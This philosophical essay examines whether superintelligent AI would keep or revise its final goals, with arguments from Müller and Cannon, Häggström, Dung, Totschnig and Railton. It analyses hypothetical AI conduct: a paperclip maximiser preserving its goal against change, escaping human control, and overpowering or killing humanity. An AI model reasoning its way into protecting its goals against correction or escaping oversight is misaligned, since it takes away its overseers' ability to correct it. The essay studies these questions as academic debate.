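They give ten others that the argument supposedly has to put beyond its reach:

- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for its actions.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may involve suffering and violate rights.
- Other things being equal, killing all humans is bad, keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and it should avoid stabbing people because that hurts them.
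- Some things matter more than its winning at Go, some goals are better than others, and consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- More overall utility is better than less.

Several of these would help AlphaGo+++ win. To bribe and dominate people, it needs to know what hurts them and what they will resist. Consistency would help too. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the same item it started with and less money for bribes. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect that AlphaGo+++ would be unable to have such thoughts.

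Häggström's main reply is that "accessible" has two meanings. A proposition is *weakly accessible* to an AI if the AI can think about whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the AI can also conclude that it is true. All ten thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since humans can think about them, but they may not all be strongly accessible, because some propositions are false. In his example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and that is a sign of its intelligence.

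Häggström then argues that some of the ten thoughts are false from AlphaGo+++'s point of view. One is Müller and Cannon's claim that killing all humans has "negative utility" if everything else is equal. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. But if everything else is equal, the number of wins is equal too, so killing everyone has zero utility. Häggström concludes that AlphaGo+++ rejects the claim because it is intelligent enough to see that the claim is false.

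This reply depends too much on what the words mean. A superintelligence that understood English would know that people who say killing is bad aren't talking about Go. If we asked it whether killing everyone is bad in the ordinary sense, it might say yes. Häggström anticipates part of this objection. He discusses what would follow if there were objective moral truths, and he regards that possibility as the main remaining weakness in his defence.

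Dung's later reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, avoids the difficulty. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what we ought to do, and might write excellent papers on ethics. But the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. So AlphaGo+++ could accept all ten thoughts in their ordinary sense and still rob the bank. Whether it would do so depends on whether moral conclusions can motivate an agent that started out caring only about Go, and the list doesn't help settle that.

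### Two attempted repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is a kind of relativism, on which no goal is better than any other. To decide whether maximising paperclips is better than minimising them, we would need a further goal as a standard, and nothing would make that goal better than its rivals. An agent that reflected on its goals would then have no better ones to discover, so even a general intelligence could have any goal.

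They think this repair is awkward because someone who warned about human extinction could say only that it was bad according to their own ethics, and couldn't even discuss the matter with a person who welcomed it. They also complain that people who argue that AI poses an existential risk neither state nor defend this assumption.

Häggström calls the consequence a straw man. He is highly sceptical about objective moral truths, yet says he discusses ethical positions almost every day. His objection seems right, since two people who both care about suffering can argue productively about factory farming without first agreeing on whether morality is objective. The repair also assumes more than the argument needs. Even if some goals are better than others, an agent might fail to discover this, or discover it without changing its own.

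In Müller and Cannon's other repair to the argument, a superintelligent AI might see that its goal was wrong but keep pursuing it because it has no motivation to change it, like someone who knows she ought to visit a sick friend and stays at home. They doubt that moral insight is possible without moral motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence could exist without any motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did.

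But an AI that lacks moral motivation can still have other motivations. A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it is strongly motivated to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon also say that this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. The AI it describes looks more like an example of the thesis, because it has great intelligence, including moral insight, and still has a terrible final goal.

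### The exchange on LessWrong

The authors also posted a summary of their paper on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk, and asked for criticism. A user called VCM, evidently Vincent Müller, answered many of the comments and in some of his answers narrowed the charge considerably.

One reader objected to the claim that superintelligent AI *would* be out of control, since most people who worry about it believe only that it *could* be. VCM confirmed that "would" meant "definitely would", but accepted that the argument might not need such a strong premise. The weaker premise is easier to defend, and people often take precautions on that basis. They buy fire insurance because a fire is possible, even if they don't expect one.

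Another reader said that the paper confuses final goals with instrumental ones, since a person who gives up making paperclips may have made them only to please her parents. VCM replied that the authors have "no theory of goals". He left open whether some goals must stay fixed before anyone can judge anything. This matters for the argument about frames, because if every judgement needs some fixed goal, there is a principled place for an AI's reflections to stop.

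VCM also admitted that the paper had left instrumental intelligence "somewhat under-defined". The idea was something like the question "If I had that utility function, what would I do?" He added that people who use this picture need to explain in detail how it applies to the machines we are actually creating, since the standard theory of rational choice doesn't. That is a fair demand, because a person who imagines being a paperclip maximiser is still reasoning with a whole human mind.

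Someone proposed AIXI as a counterexample, since it would be superintelligent and would never change its goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals, and VCM noted that the paper already said so. But this helps the critics more than the authors. AIXI isn't confined to a single frame in the way a chess program is, yet it never asks whether reward is worth having. So very broad ability doesn't *logically* require reflection on final goals. (It may still require it in practice, since nobody can build AIXI.)

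The last thought on the AlphaGo+++ list is that more overall utility is better than less. VCM explained in an answer that more utility here meant more pleasure and less pain, as it did for the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. VCM added that readers didn't have to agree with the thought, only to find it worth considering, "but on our interpretation the orthogonality thesis says that one cannot consider this". That misreads Bostrom's thesis, which places no limit on what an agent could think about, and much of the disagreement over the list comes from this misreading.

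Readers also asked where reflection would lead. VCM said the paper could be read as assuming that the results of reflection would not be random, but that isn't enough to make them safe. Müller and Cannon write that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might conclude this. They don't advocate extinction, and they add that it might not involve harming anyone. VCM stressed that Müller and Cannon weren't trying to prove that AI poses no existential risk. They had looked for the best argument that it does, and found it inadequate.

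### One sense throughout

In the same discussion, VCM offered a more formal version of the argument: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is both out of human control and able to have any goal, then there is an existential risk; there is such a prospect; so there is an existential risk. This version is valid, and it doesn't need two senses of "intelligence". VCM doubts whether a single AI could meet both conditions. He thinks an AI would have to widen its frame to escape human control in a way that threatens our existence, and that an AI able to do this would also reflect on its goals.

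So the complaint is now that one of the argument's premises may be false, rather than that the argument is invalid. Dung reads the original paper in much the same way. He takes Müller and Cannon to think that the orthogonality thesis is false in the sense of "intelligence" that the argument needs, but not in every sense.

Which premise needs the most defence depends on the sense we choose:

| What "intelligence" means in both premises | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
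|---|---|---|
| Finding the best moves in a fixed frame, as AlphaZero does | False, because the system never leaves the board | True for goals within the frame, such as winning or losing |
| Achieving goals across the real world much better than humans | Depends on whether people can build such systems and keep control of them | True unless this ability brings a kind of reflection that rules out terrible goals |
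| The whole range of human cognitive abilities, at a far higher level | Müller and Cannon accept it | True unless reflection rules out terrible goals |

Müller and Cannon's objection to the instrumental reading succeeds against the narrow sense in the first row. But Legg and Hutter's definition requires success "in a wide range of environments", which is much closer to the second row. If the argument uses that broader sense throughout, it doesn't equivocate, and the dispute is about the orthogonality thesis. The singularity claim still needs its own defence, although it may not require an AI to be better than us at everything. Dung suggests that an AI might be able to overpower humanity if it were better than us in a few strategically important areas.

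Even with one sense throughout, the three-line argument still jumps from possible goals to likely ones. An argument without that gap might run as follows:

1. There is a real chance that people will build AI that achieves its goals across the real world much better than humans do, and will lose control of it.
2. If they do, there is a real chance that the AI will have a final goal whose pursuit would kill everyone.
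3. So there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is 30 percent and the second is 20 percent, and that such an AI would succeed. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percent. The 20 percent has to be the chance of a fatal goal *given* that the AI is so capable. If great capability tends to bring reflection, and reflection tends to remove fatal goals, the figure should be lower. If it fell to 2 percent, the overall risk would be 0.6 percent.

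Müller and Cannon's concern fits best here, because it can count against the argument without refuting it. Häggström similarly says that risk is a matter of probability, so uncertainty about a premise lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at near 10 percent.

We still need evidence for the probabilities we multiply. VCM asked for a valid argument whose premises have "decent inductive support", and the second premise above would need evidence about the goals that AI systems acquire. Dung notes that the argument may not need the full orthogonality thesis, only the weaker claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals. If only three final goals were possible for a superintelligence, the thesis would be false, but we would still be in danger if one of them was fatal and developers were likely to produce it.

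### Damage without general intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They say this might be a *catastrophic* risk, a category that includes very large and lasting damage short of extinction. In their view, controlling AI would then be a very different problem, because the danger wouldn't come from a general superintelligence.

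Given this concession, it matters how capable an AI can become before it starts to reflect on its goals. Müller and Cannon don't give a threshold, but they suggest there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through kinds that allow some widening of the frame, to unlimited consideration of goals. They also mention that engineers might find a technical "middle way" in designing an AI's final goals, but don't pursue the idea. The argument for existential risk is about an AI in the middle of that continuum, with a wide enough view of the world to outmanoeuvre people and a final goal that it never questions.

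## Would an agent that can reflect on its final goals change them?

Müller and Cannon give four ways a general intelligence might keep pursuing a terrible goal: it can't reflect on the goal, it doesn't bother to, it reflects but doesn't revise the goal, or it revises the goal but doesn't act on the new one. Häggström takes only the second and third seriously. He excludes the fourth by definition, but an AI that wrote an essay against making paperclips and then kept making them would be just as dangerous, whatever we called its goal.

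Häggström is less sure whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. It would constantly reconsider its *instrumental* goals, as a paperclip maximiser must when deciding whether to buy steel or open a mine. People seem to benefit from occasionally looking at their lives from outside, and they do this more than other animals, so one might guess that a superintelligence would do it even more. Häggström admits that this is wild extrapolation, and thinks the answer may depend on how people design the AI. His main defence is therefore that reflection would rarely lead an agent to revise its final goal.

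### Judging a new goal by the old one

The argument for *goal preservation* runs as follows. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. It might expect to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only 5,000 if it switches, because it would then close most of its factories to protect the rivers. So it keeps its goal. If $U$ is its present utility function and $V$ is the proposed one, it will switch only if

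$$E[U \mid \text{switch to } V] > E[U \mid \text{keep } U].$$

$V$ determines what the agent would do after switching, but $U$ scores both options. The benefit to the rivers never enters the calculation.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary from computer science, identifies two conditions for this argument. The agent must care only about maximising its utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. An agent without this foresight could lose its goal by accident, for instance by accepting an upgrade that changed more than it expected. Greater intelligence would make such accidents less likely but wouldn't by itself make an agent care only about its utility function.

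The argument also depends on how the agent scores the future. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for ten days, or switch after the first day to wanting cakes and bake ten a day for the remaining nine. If it looks only one day ahead, both plans yield ten paperclips and it has no reason to prefer either. If it scores all ten days by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 100 and switching scores 10. But if it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, both plans score 100, and it might do even better by adopting a goal it can't fail to achieve, such as wanting everything to stay as it is.

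Of these three agents, only the one that scores its whole future by its present goal has a reason to protect that goal. Someone who wants a factory to produce paperclips for years would have good reason to build this kind of agent. But that reason comes from what the builder wants, not from the meaning of "intelligence".

### Lindenfors's question

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent AI couldn't outgrow its narrow interest in office supplies. He suggested that it might discover that preserving ecosystems is better by some more fundamental measure, and adopt that goal instead.

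Häggström replied that an AI that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that instead". This reply is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that paperclip maximisers don't switch goals for such reasons. The two kinds of AI might also behave identically for years, so we couldn't tell from its behaviour which one we had until it came across a worthier goal.

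In the same paper, Häggström concedes that his answer "has a bit of circularity to it". He assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending. That assumption would be false if, for example, there were moral truths that motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them. So his answer shows what the theory implies about Lindenfors's case but gives someone who doubts the theory no new reason to accept it.

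### An offer the maximiser can't refuse

A paperclip maximiser could also have a reason to switch by its own standard. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps it, reads its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it to pieces and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Refusing would leave few paperclips or none, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. (It has to trust the kidnapper, because after the change it will no longer care what happens to the heap.)

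The maximiser adopts its new goal because doing so serves the old one, as when the AI that Miller and colleagues describe rewrites its goal so that Alice will trust its promise. The maximiser never concludes that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. The example therefore shows that goal preservation has exceptions, but not that reflecting on what is worthwhile would change an agent's goal.

Even the exception depends on how the agent makes decisions. Häggström says the maximiser would give in under both classical theories of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, while under *evidential decision theory* it chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The example seems to fail under *functional decision theory*, a newer and more controversial approach in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output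 of its decision procedure everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of what it will do. A kidnapper that read the code of an agent that never yields to threats would see no point in threatening it. If the maximiser could have made $10^{18}$ paperclips undisturbed, being the sort of agent that refuses would get it ten times as many paperclips as the heap contains.

### The timing problem

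Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. Means-rationality is what philosophers usually call instrumental rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines it. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is meant to apply even to agents with absurd ends.

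Suppose, to simplify one of their examples, that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the day painting and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she leaves it half finished. On the first day she was working towards her goal, and on the second she didn't neglect the means to any goal she still had. According to Southan and colleagues, Marian was not irrational at any time.

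They claim only that when an agent abandons a goal, it doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has. They don't deny that pressing the button would have made a blue wall more likely, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

An obvious objection, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. If she had poured away the next day's paint instead, we would call that irrational immediately. They answer that a goal is a special kind of means. Without the paint, Marian would wake up with a goal she couldn't achieve, but without the goal she never fails at anything she wants at the time.

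But a choice of means can be irrational without leading to failure. Someone who has to catch an early flight and doesn't set an alarm has been careless, even if a barking dog wakes her in time. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* discusses a principle by the philosopher John Broome that also counts against Marian. According to Broome, if a person intends an end, believes that it depends on a certain means, and believes that the means depends on her intending it now, rationality requires her to intend the means now. On the first day, Marian intends to have a blue wall and knows that this depends on her pressing the button. By Broome's standard, she is already irrational if she doesn't intend to press it, whatever she will want the next day.

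Southan and colleagues are still right that consistency doesn't oblige Marian to go on wanting a blue wall. Broome's principle rules out only a combination of attitudes, so she could satisfy it by giving up that goal. But someone who gives up a goal in this way hasn't chosen to do so for the sake of that goal. If Marian considers dropping the goal while she still wants the wall to be blue, she can see that she won't get a blue wall if she drops it. The goal-preservation argument is about an agent that compares keeping a goal with dropping it in this way, and acts on the result.

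Another reply is that if Marian can look forward calmly to a half-painted wall, perhaps she never wanted it to *be* blue, and wanted only to paint it for as long as she felt like it. Much like Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, this saves goal preservation by making persistence part of what it is to have a goal. Southan and colleagues define a final goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence might not care about things the way people do.

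We can adopt either definition, but the choice doesn't determine which kind of goal an AI will have. If the broader definition is right, we can't infer that an AI will guard its goal from the fact that it is rational and has one. We also need to know how it evaluates its future. An AI might still persistently protect its goal because its designers or its training made it do so, and this would be just as dangerous as if rationality required it.

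### Why do people change their ends?

Müller and Cannon's main evidence that a general intelligence could revise its goals is that humans do. A woman may spend years on a political cause, then give it up and devote herself to her family. People can also consider changes whose value they can't judge in advance. In a philosophical example Müller and Cannon cite, a person has to decide whether to become a vampire without being able to know what that life would be like. Someone who takes this choice seriously doesn't seem to be calculating which option best serves a fixed final goal.

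One explanation is that people have several goals. As Müller and Cannon observe, we often reflect on our goals when two of them conflict and we have to decide which matters more. The woman may have cared about both her cause and her family from the beginning, and finally had to choose between them. An agent that wanted only paperclips would face no such conflict.

Häggström also thinks that we lack clear insight into our final goals, if we have any, so we try different ones until something suits us, and other people and the surrounding culture can easily influence us. He calls this flexibility "a symptom of the confusion that comes with the human condition". A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows exactly what it wants. Häggström compares it to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose of heroin.

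This comparison doesn't quite work, because many addicts wish they didn't want heroin and seek treatment. An addict can want a cure because he also wants other things, such as his mother's trust. A paperclip maximiser would have no similar reason to want to be cured. The addict's case supports the explanation from conflicting goals better than the one from confusion.

Dung offers a different explanation, in which our final goals are basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen. He says people don't revise these, so humans and superintelligences may both keep their final goals. But it is hard to see the woman's political cause as a means to food or oxygen. Some people also starve themselves in protest, which suggests that other ends can override even these drives. Dung doesn't rely on this explanation alone. He adds that reasoning may affect the goals of humans and AI systems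 differently.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, accepts that muddled motives probably explain some human changes of direction, but he thinks others happen because a person has formed a new view of where value comes from. The woman might have become convinced that what we owe to particular people matters more than any cause.

All these explanations could be true of the same woman. She might have loved her family all along, taken up the cause because her friends did, and later heard a good argument against it. To apply her case to a paperclip maximiser, we would need to know whether she would still have changed without any conflicting goals or outside influence. We can't find a human who lacks both, so we can learn little from humans about an agent with one clear goal. Human cases would be more relevant to an AI with many vague and competing goals.

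### What counts as a paperclip?

Even an agent with one goal has to know what its goal means. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), a chapter that Totschnig discusses, Steve Petersen asks what the paperclip maximiser would count as a paperclip. Suppose it has used up all the paper and all the people in the universe. Is a bent piece of wire still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it as one? If the AI decides that it isn't, it won't turn the whole universe into bent wire.

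A superintelligence's conduct may depend on how it interprets its goal, but that doesn't give it a reason to choose an interpretation that suits us. For example, an AI whose goal was to make paperclips could also manufacture paper if it counted only usable paperclips. If it decided that paperclips also needed users, it might keep some people alive, in whatever conditions produced the most paperclips.

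Petersen thinks designers might get around the problem by specifying objects of a certain alloy, shape and range of sizes, each within a given tolerance, instead of using the word "paperclip". The AI might then never have to reinterpret its goal. He doesn't put much weight on this possibility, and is somewhat inclined to think that any goal a superintelligence could have would be complex enough that it would have to learn what the goal involves.

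Totschnig rejects the proposed solution because technical terms depend on other terms, and the whole network depends on scientific theories that might be wrong. Since 1983, for example, the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. If a future AI overturned our physics, it might have to decide what "light" or "second" should mean in its instructions. We would face a similar problem if someone from the eighteenth century had told us to collect *phlogiston*, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. We could declare the goal meaningless, or try to work out what its author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry.

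However, learning would disrupt some goals more than others. The 1983 redefinition of the metre didn't require anyone to make longer or shorter paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser could revise its theory of light many times and still bend wire into the same shape. But an agent whose goal was to collect phlogiston would have nothing to collect once it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist. Totschnig gives good reasons to think that no description is perfectly fixed, but they don't show that every goal will change much as an agent learns.

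The goal-preservation argument applies only partly here. An AI that already has a definite interpretation of "paperclip" can use that interpretation to compare the alternatives, and will usually keep it. But if its present goal doesn't specify whether unusable clips count, the AI has to decide that in some other way.

In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom acknowledges that an AI might suffer "ontological crises", in which it discovers that its earlier ways of thinking about values rested on confusion. He hopes people could give an AI a final value that stays essentially the same as the AI comes to understand it better, but says that how to do this is an open question. Totschnig thinks we can't count on this, because we can't predict how an AI much more capable than we are will understand the world. He thinks an AI that reinterprets its goal in this way is, for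 all practical purposes, deciding for itself what its goal will be.

### Would a general AI need a reason for its goal?

Totschnig's other argument would apply even to a goal with a perfectly clear meaning. He says a general AI would understand that a goal gets its force from some value or principle it is supposed to serve, and that without such support it is "irrelevant and moot". Someone who makes paperclips so that offices can keep papers together has a reason to stop once the offices have enough. Totschnig concludes that a general AI would adopt a goal only if it seemed valid in light of values the AI recognised.

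In Häggström's description, the maximiser judges a new goal by how many paperclips it could make by switching to it. Here it would instead ask what justifies making paperclips at all. Totschnig argues that we should expect it to change its goal on any of four main theories about where values come from: the objective world, the agent's own faculty of reason, its evolution, or its subjective will.

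But the demand for support has to stop somewhere. If making paperclips needs a value behind it, we can ask what supports that value, and so on. An agent might eventually reach something it values without any further reason, and this would be its final goal in Bostrom's sense. Totschnig needs to show that making paperclips couldn't be such a goal. The office example doesn't show this, because the person in it makes paperclips only as a means. An AI could also understand that humans demand reasons for their goals and still not demand one for its own.

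Totschnig says that advocates of goal preservation imagine future AI too much like today's machines, which carry out whatever task people give them. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that he makes the opposite mistake, projecting our ideas about ourselves onto AI. This seems fair, since his main model of an agent that judges its own goals is a reflective human being. In his abstract, he claims only that a general AI "may very well" modify its final goal, but later in the paper he writes that we can be *sure* it won't pursue just any goal we give it. His arguments support the more cautious claim much better.

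Even if Totschnig is right, the outcome might not be safe. He describes his conclusion as both good and bad news, because we needn't fear a paperclip maximiser but also can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under our control. An AI that rejected a goal of making paperclips might also reject a goal of serving humanity.

### Where might goals settle?

Häggström describes a picture, suggested to him by Armstrong, in which every possible final goal is a point in a space. An agent that revises its goal moves from one point to another, and it may reach a point where it stays. The orthogonality thesis suggests that most points are ones where an agent could stay. If every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and follow the same moral truth, there would be only one such point. Häggström also mentions that there could be an intermediate number, or that an agent's goals might never settle.

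A small model shows why the number matters. Suppose an AI gives weight $g$ to paperclips and $1-g$ to ecosystems, and each round of reflection changes $g$ according to a fixed rule. The table shows where $g$ ends up under three rules.

| New weight after each round | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 | Resting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0.4 | 0.6 | Every weight |
| $3g^2 - 2g^3$ | Approaches 0 | Approaches 1 | 0 and 1, plus an unstable one at 0.5 |
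| $g/2$ | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | 0 |

Under the middle rule, the first round changes a weight of 0.4 to about 0.35 and a weight of 0.6 to about 0.65. Later rounds push the two further apart, until one AI cares almost only about ecosystems and the other almost only about paperclips. If the designers aim for a weight of 0.45 and accidentally produce 0.55, the error stays the same size forever under the first rule and eventually makes no difference under the last. Under the middle rule, the AI ends up at the opposite extreme from the one it would have reached from 0.45.

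If reflection worked like the middle rule, people might be able to *build* an AI with almost any goal, but the AI might not keep that goal. This would be a form of the convergence that Armstrong considered very unlikely when he defended the orthogonality thesis.

Häggström thinks that with an intermediate number of resting points, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but more than if there were only one. Designers would have to find out which resting points would be good for people, then start the AI in the *basin of attraction* of one of them, the region from which its goals would move towards that point.

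## Would a system that understands morality be moved by it?

Häggström describes an extreme case in which every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and follow the same moral truth. In that case, a superintelligence that began with a terrible goal would end up with a good one. An agent might also acquire decent goals while it was learning to think, and so never have a terrible one. Either way, a highly capable AI could have good goals even if its designers had done nothing to provide them.

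### Learning to think and learning to cooperate

The philosopher Peter Railton defends a version of the idea that good goals come with learning. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common source. Responding well to ethical considerations, in his sense, means both noticing things like harm or unfairness and acting appropriately. If he is right, engineers could not leave ethics out of a general intelligence without damaging the intelligence too.

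Much of Railton's evidence comes from babies. An infant has to trust her eyes before she can check that they are reliable, because any check would rely on her own faculties. She can correct her expectations later. Railton thinks she has to treat people in the same way, since a baby who relied on nobody without proof that they were reliable would never have the experiences that could provide it. In their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or the promise of a reward. Railton reports that two-year-olds are about as good at solving problems alone as chimpanzees of the same age. But they can already join in a shared task and divide the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees don't do, and he credits this willingness to cooperate with much of what humans later achieved, including language.

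Learning to predict people also teaches a child a good deal about ethics. She has to understand what others want, even when she wants something else, and distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. By age three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is harmful or unfair.

Railton finds some support in adults too. Research indicates that psychopaths, popularly imagined as cold and brilliant, have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Some manipulative people are intelligent and benefit greatly from other people's trust, but Railton answers that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one. He imagines a community of self-driving cars that pool their data. They would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that each kept their data for their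 own advantage.

The cars show that cooperation helps learning, but they could cooperate without caring about anyone outside the group. A paperclip maximiser could run a million copies of itself that shared everything they learned and wanted only paperclips. The manipulators are also more worrying than Railton's answer suggests. Humans have already built the community and written down much of what it knows, so a machine that could only exploit that community might still be very dangerous.

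The developmental story also has a gap. Railton says a machine wouldn't need human feelings to be ethical, because it could model people's goals and give them weight for their own sake. The need to predict people explains why a machine would model their goals, but not why it would give them any weight. Railton adds that humans would be more valuable to a superintelligence as partners than as "peons or fodder", though he admits this is speculation. That would give the machine an instrumental reason to treat us well, for as long as we had something to offer.

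### Clever people and good causes

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that intelligence and goals are independent in practice, partly because of history. As Dung summarises the argument, very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the population did not. The researchers' intelligence seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism.

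This evidence is hard to interpret, because many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had urgent reasons to leave regardless of their intelligence. It also concerns humans, most of whom already have some sympathy for others. Aaronson thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't believe that education improves people morally. But education could help someone who already hates cruelty to recognise it in a government's policies, and have no such effect on an agent that never minded cruelty. Aaronson grants that an AI might master human moral philosophy and never use it to question its paperclip directive, but he denies that this is trivial.

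The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues more generally, in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), that an AI vastly more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Similarly, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would stop being indifferent if he were fully rational, because he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is. We can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, just as we can imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution. But we would expect a real superintelligence to accept evolution, because it would be good at reasoning in general. The blogger still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50 percent.

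Evolution is a poor comparison because rejecting it leads to false predictions about fossils and genes, while wanting paperclips doesn't require any false predictions. The blogger also compares moral truths with mathematical ones, which we can't observe either but which a superintelligence would surely know. In reply, a reader pictured all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many centres, each a coherent and defensible set of views. Reasoning leads a thinker towards one of these centres, but nothing shows which one is true. If so, an AI that started out wanting paperclips might reason its way to wanting them more coherently. The blogger disagrees and holds that reasoning can also reveal truths that our starting beliefs don't contain.

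### Knowing without caring

In the journal *Analysis*, Dung gives Railton the same answer as Müller and Cannon do. He argues that a superintelligence could excel at ethics without caring about it. Like Häggström, he relies on the argument for goal preservation.

Dung recognises that Railton hypothesises only that morality would tend to develop along with intelligence, not that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung says this hypothesis is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis but would still undermine the argument for existential risk.

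Dung's reply is an argument against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral, but it doesn't show that moral superintelligence is unlikely. He starts with an agent that already wants only paperclips and explains why it wouldn't change, but he doesn't tell us how often learning would produce such an agent. Suppose people build a hundred superintelligent systems, and ninety-five of them come to care about others as they learn. Dung could be right that the other five will keep their terrible goals however much ethics they read, and Railton could also be right that such systems are rare.

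Dung also says that anyone who wants to undermine the thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals in order to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He says the entanglement argument doesn't attempt this, which seems unfair to Railton. In Railton's account, infants can't learn much unless they are curious and inclined to cooperate, and those are motives as well as abilities. Railton's argument may still fall short, because a machine could learn from the written record of human cooperation without ever having been inclined to cooperate. Dung's better evidence against Railton is that programs trained by reward can become very skilled at pursuing pointless goals.

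### The Moral Realism Tall Order

Suppose a superintelligent Go player works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. Häggström expects it to respond that it cares about Go and not about the Commandments. The Commandments might have more effect on it if they were the objective truth about morality, but he thinks three things would have to be true:

- *Moral realism*: there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
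- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what these truths are. (Häggström calls this a kind of moral cognitivism, a term that philosophers usually use for the weaker view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false.)
- A strong kind of *moral internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.

Häggström calls this package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), he had already raised moral realism as a possible weakness in Bostrom's theory. He is sceptical of the package but accepts that, if true, it defeats most of his own case for goal preservation.

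A forum post, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, it tends to bring true moral beliefs. The post adds that believing something is wrong gives an agent a reason and a motive not to do it, and concludes that a superintelligence will probably be moral. One reader replied that several tendencies toward a conclusion don't make it probable. If a superintelligence had a 70 percent chance of finding the moral truth, a 70 percent chance of then being moved by it, and a 70 percent chance of that motive outweighing its others, the overall chance would be only about 34 percent. The same reader pointed out that an AI could be clever enough to disempower humanity but not nearly clever enough to discover moral truth.

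The usual form of internalism is also weaker than Häggström's package requires. What Dung calls strong internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has *some* reason or motive to do it. That motive could still be outweighed by a stronger one, so a paperclip maximiser might be slightly reluctant to kill everyone and do it anyway.

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and still doesn't find it reassuring. The standard objection to internalism is the *amoralist*, someone who understands morality very well and doesn't care about it. She might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that she is making a sincere moral judgment when she says "stealing is wrong". Perhaps she means that other people call stealing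 wrong.

Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, but not that such a system is impossible. In the same way, all bachelors are unmarried, but a husband who calls himself a bachelor is still married.

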